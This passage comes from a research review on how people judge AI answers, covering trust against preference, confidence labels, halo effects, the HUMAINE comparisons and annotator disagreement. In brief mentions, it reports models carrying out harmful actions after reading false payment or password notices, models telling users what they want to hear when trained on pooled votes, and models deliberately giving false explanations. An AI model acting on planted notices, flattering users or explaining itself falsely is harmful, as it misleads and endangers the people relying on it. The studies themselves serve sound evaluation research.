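Each percentage in the first two columns is based on roughly 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two versions could easily be chance. The main evidence for two-sided arguments is a seven-point drop in accepted wrong answers, which falls within that range. The increase in accepted right answers with the full reasoning is just large enough to stand out from chance. The best-supported result is that judgments were poor in every group, given that random guessing would get 50%.

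Whether people found an explanation helpful was a bad guide to whether they judged the answer correctly. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full reasoning in 56.5%. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. But they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

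Knowledge made a larger difference than any explanation. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. The groups are small, but the gap is consistent with the comments in Łajewska and Balog's experiment, where people relied on what they knew and had little basis for judging when they knew nothing.

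### Confidence and source labels

Most people won't read a long explanation with every answer, and a short label takes less effort to read. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a question and an answer that was either right or wrong. The question was about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The errors in the wrong answers were watering the plant every day, multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, and starting the drug at five times the correct dose.

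A control group saw no label. The others saw a confidence level in words, the same level in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked about trust again.

Before learning this, people hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers 3.78 for accuracy on average and wrong answers 3.63. The gap in trust was even smaller, at 0.08 standard deviations. If the trust ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random reader of a right answer would trust the chatbot more than a random reader of a wrong one only about 52% of the time.

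Warren and colleagues assigned high or low confidence labels to answers independently of whether the answers were right, so the labels contained no information about correctness. People still rated high-confidence answers as more accurate, with an average of 3.77 compared with 3.62 for low-confidence answers. This difference was about as large as the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers. The experiment shows that people respond to confidence labels, but it can't show whether reliable labels would help them.

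The label's format mattered little. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with word labels or source icons than with percentages (by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations), and no format clearly differed from having no label. This comparison probably understates the labels' influence because it combines the high and low versions of each confidence format, which push trust in opposite directions.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the format no longer had a detectable effect, and the trust gap between right and wrong answers rose to 1.9 standard deviations. Warren and colleagues see this as a sign that labels may have limited impact in practice. But a confidence label is a clue to whether an answer is correct, which people no longer need once they've been told. In everyday use, nobody tells them, so they often act on their first impression.

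After people learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if it had been labeled high confidence and 0.41 points if it had been labeled low confidence. The larger drop after confident errors is a reason for developers to be cautious about displaying high confidence.

People may also have understood the labels differently. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work.

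The topic affected trust more than the labels did. People trusted the medical answers least, which seems sensible because a wrong dose can do more harm than bad advice about watering a plant. But among people who saw a confidence signal, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers did not differ reliably by topic, so their caution about medicine did not make them noticeably better at recognising wrong medical answers.

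### Choosing between answers and rating them singly

Warren and colleagues note that these labels might have had larger effects if people had seen two versions side by side. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) collected both separate and comparative judgments from the same 99 people. Participants imagined they were reporters choosing a headline with the help of AI assistants. They read 11 kinds of response, some with an explanation, some without, and some with an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make false. After each response, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I trust this assistant." At the end, they ranked three groups of responses by trustworthiness.

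The ratings showed no reliable differences between the kinds of response. Average trust was close to 4 out of 5 for all of them, including those with false explanations. In the rankings, most differences were statistically clear, and responses with deliberately false explanations ranked below those with sincere ones. Sharma and colleagues infer that people can identify misleading responses when they can compare them with others, but are poor at it when they see only one.

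Part of the contrast between the rankings and the trust ratings comes from the task. A ranking makes people put responses in order even if they trust them almost equally. If everyone sees the same tiny difference, the rankings will be nearly unanimous even though the ratings are almost identical. People also rated their trust in an assistant but ranked the responses, and they did the ranking last, after reading every response.

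Another problem with the claim that explanations raise trust is that, in the rankings, the response without an explanation opened with a statement that the model had thought carefully about its answer. Some participants wrote that this kind of statement made a response less trustworthy, so the responses with explanations may have ranked higher partly because they lacked it. Participants also disagreed about explanations, since some gave the lack of one as a reason for trust and others as a reason for distrust.

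Besides magnifying small differences, comparing answers can alert annotators to a possible error. For example, one of the two answers about the Moon landing gives the date as 20 July and the other as 16 July. An annotator who sees them separately might think each is probably right. When the answers appear together, the annotator can see that they contradict each other and has to doubt at least one, though the comparison doesn't show which date is wrong.

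Annotators can also agree more closely on comparisons than on single ratings. In *Beyond Belief*, a paper about misinformation and AI models, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two people judge short AI-written texts on subjects such as elections, health and finance. In one task, they answered "Which item in the pair appears more trustworthy?" for 200 pairs, with a tie option. They gave the same response for 174 pairs (87%), with a kappa of 0.786. They picked opposite winners in only 15 pairs, and the other 11 disagreements involved a tie.

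In the other task, the annotators rated 180 texts one at a time from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating to 46.1% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.351, or 0.392 when close ratings counted as partial agreement. One annotator averaged 3.53 and the other 2.75, a difference in strictness that matters much less when annotators compare texts. The two tasks used different texts, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the format, but they are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that experts agreed more when they compared paintings directly.

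The 87% measures agreement about how trustworthy the texts would seem to an ordinary reader, not about whether the annotators themselves believed them. Two annotators also checked the facts in 150 of the texts and found none that was verifiably false, so annotators rarely identified the less trustworthy-looking text by catching an error.

Agreement about the facts was much lower. The two fact-checkers both examined 60 of the texts and often disagreed about which were true and which were impossible to verify. Kappa was 0.151, probably in part because most texts fell into one category.

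### Acting on an answer

A decision about whether to act depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose someone thinks an answer has a probability p of being right. Acting on it brings a benefit b if it is right and a cost c if it is wrong. On average, acting is worthwhile if

p > c / (b + c)

In the experiment with exam problems, participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, whether they accepted or rejected the answer. To earn the most, they should have accepted any answer they thought was more than 50% likely to be right. For a drug dose, where a mistake might do nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 90%.

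Choosing the more trusted of two answers requires no threshold, so the choice doesn't show whether the annotator would act on that answer. Suppose an annotator sees the two Moon landing answers together and gives the 20 July answer a 60% chance of being right and the 16 July answer 40%. The annotator will choose the 20 July answer, which is correct. But someone who will print the date in a book may have a threshold of 90% and should not rely on either answer without looking it up.

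Conversely, a person who picks the right answer in a comparison may rely on the wrong one when it appears alone. If the same annotator had seen only the 16 July answer, its fluent detail might have raised the estimate to 75%, which is enough for a casual quiz. People usually see one answer at a time, as Sharma and colleagues point out, so pairwise trust judgments may make people seem better protected against errors than they are.

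An annotator can rate a single answer from 1 to 5, but a 4 may mean "probably right" to one annotator and "safe to use without checking" to another. To interpret the rating, a researcher has to know what each annotator would do with an answer they trusted that much.

Asking people how often they check AI answers is also no substitute for observing them. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that 94.7% claimed to verify AI answers some of the time. Ding's participants looked at the addresses of the citations for about one answer in ten. The two figures are compatible, because checking one answer in ten is checking some of the time. But only the observed rate indicates how many answers go unchecked, and even that rate counts a glance at a web address as a check.

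Asking people whether they trust an answer may also change how they use it. Kanaan and colleagues found such an effect in AI models, which they gave false notices about payments, passwords and schedules. Five models first rated how credible each notice was and then received a request to act on it. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases where they had rated the notice untrustworthy. When the researchers left out the rating, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. People may not behave the same way, but an annotator who has just rated an answer's trustworthiness may well look at it more carefully than someone who simply wanted to know the date. A study of how often people rely on wrong answers should therefore include a group that never sees the trust question.

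## Studies that ask about overall preference and about trust or accuracy

Researchers have to ask a trust question and a preference question about the same answers to find out whether the two questions give different results. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, runs the largest such study, HUMAINE.

### Five questions after one conversation

For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. Each person chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models side by side. Every message went to both models, so the two conversations differed only in the replies. After at least three exchanges, the person compared the models on five questions and could answer "A", "B" or "tie" each time:

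| Question | What it covers | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Core Task Performance & Reasoning | Doing the task and reasoning soundly | 32% (ages 18–34) to 39% (55 and over) |
| Interaction Fluidity & Adaptiveness | Managing the conversation and responding to the user | Between 10% and 65% |
| Communication Style & Presentation | Language, tone, personality and level of detail | 17–20%, depending on age |
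| Trust, Ethics & Safety | Reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety | 65% |
| Overall Winner | Everything | 10% |

People named an overall winner in 90% of comparisons but called trust a tie in 65%. So in at least 55% of comparisons, a person preferred one model overall but trusted both equally.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below it, the order depended on the question. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, was in the group just behind the top two overall. It ranked 2nd on fluidity but 7th on task performance and 12th on trust. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, ranked 2nd on task performance but 8th on both communication and fluidity. One passage of the paper lists Gemini 2.5 Pro first on communication, while another lists DeepSeek V3.

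Some of the movement on trust is probably noise. Each model took part in about 1,700 comparisons on average. About 1,540 of these produced an overall winner, but only about 600 produced a winner on trust. The leader on trust has also changed between versions of the data. Grok-3 was narrowly ahead in Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), an earlier account with 27 models, and Prolific advised caution because the measure was noisy. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the later ranking by Petrova and colleagues.

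Trust scores from this project are also easy to misread. In December 2025, VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a trust score of 69%, up from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score is how often the model ranked first on the trust question across demographic groups, not the share of people who trusted it. A model can rank first when only 20% of people pick it on trust, if 15% pick its opponent and 65% call a tie.

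The share of overall verdicts that were ties rose with age, from 9.7% among people aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Ties on task performance also rose with age, but ties on communication hardly varied. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. But people chose their own topics, so the difference may instead reflect the different conversations each age group had. The paper doesn't break down ties on trust by age.

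Age affected the rankings as well. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. The differences in opinion are probably smaller than these shifts suggest, because many models have nearly equal scores and a few votes can move a model several places. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers more than 100,000 comparisons up to June 2026, estimates that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge.

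### Why most trust judgments ended in ties

One explanation is that the models hardly differ. Prolific suggests that the top models have reached a similar standard of safety. That explanation is less plausible for reliability, because the project compares small models such as Mistral Nemo with large ones such as Claude Opus 4, and they are unlikely to get facts wrong equally often.

Another explanation is that the conversations gave people no chance to judge a model's ethics, safety or trustworthiness. Sport and cooking were among the most common topics, and a chat about football rarely tests a model's ethics. Petrova and colleagues lean towards this view and recommend special scenarios, such as requests for high-stakes advice. This explanation fits ethics and safety better than trust, though, because an AI model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, and the reliability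 of the information matters in all of those.

Another possibility is that the models differed but people couldn't tell. In a short summary of the paper, Petrova and colleagues write that people find it much harder to say which model they trust than which one won. This is plausible because people seeking information often lack the knowledge to check a reply.

The question combines trust with ethics and safety, which makes all three explanations harder to test. Someone who thinks A is more reliable but both models are equally safe could reasonably answer "A" or "tie". The 65% is therefore not an estimate of how often people would call a tie if they were asked only which reply they believed.

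The explanations do predict different results if a researcher changes the conversations or gives people more information:

| Reason for the ties | Conversations about drug doses or investments | One model makes a planted error | People see a fact-check of both replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models do not differ | Ties stay common | Ties fall | Ties stay common |
| There is no occasion to judge | Ties fall | Ties fall | Ties stay common |
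| People cannot tell | Ties stay common | Ties stay common | Ties fall |

Prolific has released the votes with a topic label for each conversation, so anyone can check without a new experiment whether ties on trust are rarer in conversations about health than in ones about sport. A new round could also split the trust question into its parts and add buttons for "this didn't come up" and "I can't tell". Prolific has since started HUMAINE Health, which compares the public's judgments of AI health advice with practising clinicians' checks of the same models.

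### How much factual errors counted in 2023

If people often prefer a model without trusting it more, their preferences must depend largely on things other than trust. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much they do in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 texts, mostly from AI models, including news summaries, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

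The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and so did inconsistencies, where the text misreported information from the prompt.

People can only mark an answer down for errors they notice, so the low weight of factual errors may reflect missed errors more than indifference. In a second experiment with a similar set of tasks, crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while experts found them in 20.3%. These crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The people who scored overall quality had no such instruction, so they probably missed even more. How serious an error is also matters, because a refusal makes an answer useless and one wrong detail often doesn't.

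### Mismatched answers and the halo effect

Hosking and colleagues also included some mismatched answers, which the same model had written for a different prompt, as an attention check. Annotators passed the check more than 97% of the time by rating the mismatched answer below the one beside it.

Annotators correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although showing an answer under the wrong prompt doesn't introduce either kind of error. They did this despite instructions that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly decided an answer was bad and then assumed it contained errors. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgments of separate qualities.

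Annotators did not, however, report more repetition, refusals or formatting errors in the mismatched answers. Repetition is easier to spot than a factual error, so people may rely on their overall impression mainly when checking is hard. Some annotators may also have misunderstood the task. If a question is about a kettle and the answer accurately describes a toaster, they might well call the answer factually incorrect, despite the instructions.

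The order of questions also affected overall scores. The crowdworkers who checked for errors gave their overall score last, and it followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. HUMAINE also asks its overall question last, after the four specific ones, so its overall verdicts may reflect trust and task performance more than answers to a preference question asked alone would. This makes the gap between 65% and 10% ties more striking.

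### Assertive wording

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about style and left out answers that refused the request. Crowdworkers and experts found factual errors in these shares of the remaining answers:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

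Crowdworkers found errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones. Experts found them about twice as often. An assertive tone therefore made answers seem more accurate than they were. Complex language did not clearly have this effect on the crowdworkers.

The experts checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between crowdworkers and experts on assertive answers is too large to be chance, but the experts were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing. The researchers also combined several crowdworkers' replies into a majority verdict, so if only one person in four noticed an error, it was recorded as no error. Individual crowdworkers may have done somewhat better than these figures suggest.

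Assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. That figure is harder to interpret because the people who rated assertiveness were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and good answers are usually persuasive. Cautious answers got the lowest overall scores, but the instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

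The models in these experiments, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2, are very old, so the exact weights and error rates won't apply to current models. The general result has held up better. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junlong Li and others, which found that people favoured answers that supported their own stance and were less sensitive to errors than advanced AI models were. The large label experiment by Warren and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in 2026, with people rating wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones.

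Preferences also partly reflect an answer's substance. In the fact-counting study of Search Arena, voters tended to choose the answer with more relevant facts. Prolific found that people in HUMAINE rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, although a model trained on the pooled votes would still become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear.

The clearest revision concerns the halo effect. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, studied answers based on retrieved documents, which is what RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means. For each of 65 topics, they had three answers by people and three by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Five crowdworkers compared each pair on seven criteria:

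- which response better answers the query
- which is easier to follow
- which has a more consistent writing style
- which looks at more aspects of the topic
- which explains things in more detail
- which is clearer about how different views fit together
- which is better overall

The overall question required a winner, while the other six allowed a neutral answer. The researchers combined the five workers' replies into one verdict per criterion and measured the correlations between criteria, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.18, between covering more aspects and being easy to follow, to 0.57, between covering more aspects and explaining in more detail. Overall quality correlated most strongly with answering the query (0.52).

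These results rule out a complete halo effect. If each worker had chosen the same answer on all seven criteria, the combined verdicts would have been identical across criteria, however much the workers disagreed with one another. Careless clicking could also lower the correlations, and some probably occurred. Agreement between workers, on a measure similar to kappa, averaged only 0.19, rising to 0.41 after the researchers removed the workers whom a statistical model rated least competent. But careless clicking would not make content criteria correlate more strongly with one another than with presentation criteria.

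GPT-4o distinguished less between the criteria than the crowd did. When it judged the same pairs, its verdicts on each criterion had an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.81 with its verdicts on the others. This statistic usually gives higher values than the one used for the crowd, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-4o had a stronger halo effect.

Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness because judging it requires comparing the answer with its sources in detail. Their workers could see which answer was more detailed or easier to follow. The mismatched answers suggest that people rely on overall impressions most when they judge accuracy, so the study shows that annotators can separate visible qualities but does not show whether they can separate trust from liking.

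### When trust and overall evaluation coincide

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people do not separate overall preference from trust or accuracy. In the study, 505 American adults read 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each person saw one of four labels for who had written the comments, or no label. They rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. At the end, they rated their trust in the commenter and gave an overall evaluation covering qualities such as helpfulness and competence.

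| Label | Logic of flawed comments | Trust in commenter | Overall evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 | 3.11 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 | 3.15 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 | 3.23 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.63 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 | 3.91 |

Trust and overall evaluation correlated at 0.89, which is about as high as possible. Questionnaires contain some random error, so even two that measure the same thing don't correlate perfectly. Given the reliability of these two (0.84 and 0.89), the expected maximum is √(0.84 × 0.89) = 0.86. The observed correlation is slightly higher, perhaps because people filled in both questionnaires at the same sitting. Differences between labels contribute little to the correlation, since the label explains only about 12% of the variation in either rating.

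People also rated the logic of the same flawed comments almost a point higher when the label named a human as the main author. The label barely affected ratings of sound comments. This resembles the halo effect in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, except that here the ratings were influenced by an impression of the source rather than of the answer.

The 0.89 applies only to ratings of a commenter, which people gave once, after reading 32 comments of very mixed quality, and not to judgments of separate answers. The two questionnaires also overlap in content, because judging someone competent partly means judging that they can be trusted. Trust may also have followed from judgments of the comments. Someone who saw nothing wrong with the flawed arguments had good reason to trust the commenter and to think well of them, so the two ratings could agree even if liking the commenter didn't cause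 the trust.

### A separate measure or overall liking

HUMAINE's pilot study, in which 514 Americans rated AI models on 30 qualities, falls between these results. Petrova and colleagues tried to fit a statistical model with five underlying qualities to the ratings. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the ratings gave no basis for separating the two. Ratings of trust and safety were "relatively more distinct" but still correlated with general performance.

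The evidence suggests that trust judgments are related to preference judgments but not identical to them. In HUMAINE, people called 65% ties on trust. They would have called about 10% if they had simply been reporting their preference, as the strongest version of the liking view holds. The 0.89 correlation and the effects of tone and mismatched prompts on judgments of accuracy are evidence that trust is not fully separate from preference either.

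The response options may explain much of the conflict. In HUMAINE, people who didn't know whether an answer was true could call a tie. Nahar and colleagues' participants had to give a rating, and Hosking and colleagues' annotators had to answer yes or no, so both groups had more reason to rely on their general impression. No one has tried removing the tie option from HUMAINE's trust question, but if this explanation is right, most of the tied votes would then go to the overall winner, and the trust results would be much closer to the overall preference results.

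The existing HUMAINE votes allow a partial test. People named a winner on trust in 35% of comparisons, and those votes can be checked against their choice of overall winner. If the two nearly always matched, the trust question mainly records when people decline to judge. If they often differed, people were weighing something else when they answered the trust question. Petrova and colleagues don't report how often the two matched.

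Even that comparison would be imperfect, because someone who answers both questions may try to be consistent. A cleaner design would show the same pairs of answers to two groups, asking one only about preference and the other only about trust. In some pairs, the better-written answer should contain a known error, as in the Moon landing example. The trust question adds information about accuracy if the trust group avoids the error more often than the preference group, but not if both groups choose the same answers and only explain their choices differently.

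## Datasets with several annotators per item

When only one person judges a pair of answers, researchers can't tell whether anyone else would have made the same choice. A few datasets contain several people's judgments of the same pair, so researchers can count how often annotators disagree and look for the reasons. It is harder to tell whether annotators disagree because their tastes differ or because each of them might choose differently if asked again.

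### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two such datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They either called a tie or picked the better answer and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. Two of the four were crowdworkers and two were experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset with about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

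They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had a significant preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences for opposite answers. Weighted kappa was low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The share of diverging pairs rises with the number of annotators, because one dissenter is enough to make a pair diverge. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better answer 88% of the time. Two annotators will then oppose each other on about 21% of pairs, but four will split on 40%. MultiPref's 39% could therefore arise even if any two annotators opposed each other on only about a fifth of pairs.

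The definition also leaves out disagreements in which one person picks an answer and another calls a tie. These may be common, since ties make up 26% of the MultiPref judgments that *ResponseRank* analyses. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-written research ideas gave the same response 44% of the time but picked opposite winners only 10%. Doctors in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) also agreed little about long medical answers, but in most of their disagreements they did not pick opposite winners.

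The standard release of HelpSteer2, with only about 10,000 pairs, contains less disagreement than Zhang and colleagues found because it leaves out pairs with high disagreement. Wang and colleagues explain a similar filter on HelpSteer3-Preference by saying that large disagreement suggests either that the task is too subjective or that annotators missed something important. Such a filter can therefore remove real differences of opinion as well as mistakes.

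### Ten sources of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they agreed. The table shows how often each cause appeared:

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
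| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

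In one MultiPref prompt, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and annotators can reasonably differ over which is more useful. In an example of an unclear task, a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the software in the first person, while the other plays the part by showing a command prompt.

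The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. A long answer is often also more complex and has more headings, so a coder may have to list all three when annotators disagree about it. The coders agreed only moderately on the full set of causes for a pair, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The samples are also small, and even with 100 pairs, a figure of 14% could easily be seven points too high or too low.

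Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them. The coding gives only limited support for this, because it shows how the two answers differ but not that the difference caused the disagreement. If an annotator clicked at random on the necklace pair, a coder would still see one long answer and one short one and could attribute the disagreement to verbosity. The "errors" category also refers to errors in the answers, which coders can miss just as annotators do, so the 14% and 24% figures may be too low.

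Their attempt to predict disagreement from the text alone provides better evidence. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing, but models that predict a spread of opinions did better. Given one pair of answers that strongly divided annotators and one that they agreed on, the best of these models would identify the divided pair about 62% of the time in MultiPref and 65% in HelpSteer2. If annotators clicked carelessly on all pairs alike, there would be nothing to predict. But close calls are also partly predictable from the text, and people are most likely to reverse their own judgments on them.

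Studies of individual annotators don't settle whether carelessness explains disagreement either. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record what annotators read and found no link between reading less of an answer and disagreeing more, which is some evidence against carelessness. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated a reliability score for each MultiPref annotator and found that most were reliable but a sizeable minority had low scores. A low score may mean that an annotator is careless, but a careful annotator with unusual tastes could also get one.

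### Responses that may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper about training AI systems on human feedback, argue that many responses don't reflect stable preferences at all. They accept that people usually have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their concern is with unfamiliar or value-laden judgments, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral. They distinguish four types of response:

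- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference but has to say something. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out. An annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem balanced or evasive.
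- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as confusion or inattention. One annotator gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, and usually stays the same over time and across different wordings of the question.

Researchers should discard non-attitudes, ask about constructed preferences more carefully, fix tasks that produce artifacts, and train models on genuine preferences, including those that conflict.

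Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' replies. Among 683 pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, they counted 136 (20%) as inconsistent because the scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies. The replies in the other 71 differed, so people may have had good reason to score them differently.

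The closest test used the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common each type is in PRISM, since the sample contains only inconsistent scores. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which subjects people can have preferences about. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The matching also didn't require the surrounding conversation to be the same, and a different conversation could change how good a reply seems.

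The second test used PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of differently worded prompts that they considered equivalent. Annotators' scores for the two versions differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. Large differences were rare for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) but more common for two requests about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems (24%). One person scored one reactor request 100 and the other 0. One version mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", so some annotators may have seen a difference in substance that the researchers did not.

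They report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50. They then compared votes from all annotators with votes from only the more consistent half and only the less consistent half. The label flipped for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two counts (28 of 150). Removing the less consistent half flips the label for only 17 prompts, or about 11%.

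"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here, since it refers to how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, relative to random groups of that person's scores. Someone who gives 5 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a pupil's home address is counted as more inconsistent on privacy, though both scores may be sensible. The more consistent half also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the other half therefore removes many of the more lenient annotators, which could flip labels even if everyone's opinion was stable.

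The paper shows that some people give very different scores to the same item, but not that such responses are common enough to explain most disagreement between annotators.

### Judging the same pair twice

Repeat judgments can separate the two explanations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that subtracting people's disagreement with themselves from their disagreement with one another leaves only the lasting differences between them. If p is an annotator's own probability of picking answer A, then

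disagreement between two people − one person's disagreement with themselves = 2 × variance of p across annotators

When A gets 73% of votes on a pair, two randomly chosen people will disagree 39% of the time. Asking people to judge the same pair twice shows how often they disagree with themselves, and this rate can be subtracted from the 39%. The difference is zero if everyone picks A with a probability of 73%, because people then disagree with themselves as often as with each other. It is the full 39 percentage points if 73% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. This method assumes that people judge afresh the second time. If they remember their first choice and repeat it, they will seem more stable than they are.

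*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Ten people judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices:

| First choice | Same side after three days |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
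| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The researchers also selected pairs of answers that differed greatly in content, so choices between more similar answers may be even less stable.

A rate of 68% would result if people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time. Four equally inconsistent annotators with identical tastes would then split on 59% of pairs, well above the 39% in MultiPref. However, some of the changed responses may have been ties rather than reversals. If ties were as common as in the study's main data (18%), the same calculation gives splits on about a third of pairs. Inconsistency of this size could therefore produce most of MultiPref's disagreement without any difference in taste, though the two projects used different people and answers, so this doesn't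 show that it did. Still, a high rate of disagreement is not by itself evidence that annotators want different things.

Inattention probably does not fully explain such changes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were. They gave the top score in 46 of 48 checks where the answers were identical, so they were evidently paying attention. Yet when they saw earlier pairs again in reverse order, they gave exactly the same rating for overall similarity only 16 times out of 24, for meaning 19 times, and for form 18 times.

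### Agreement by criterion and unit

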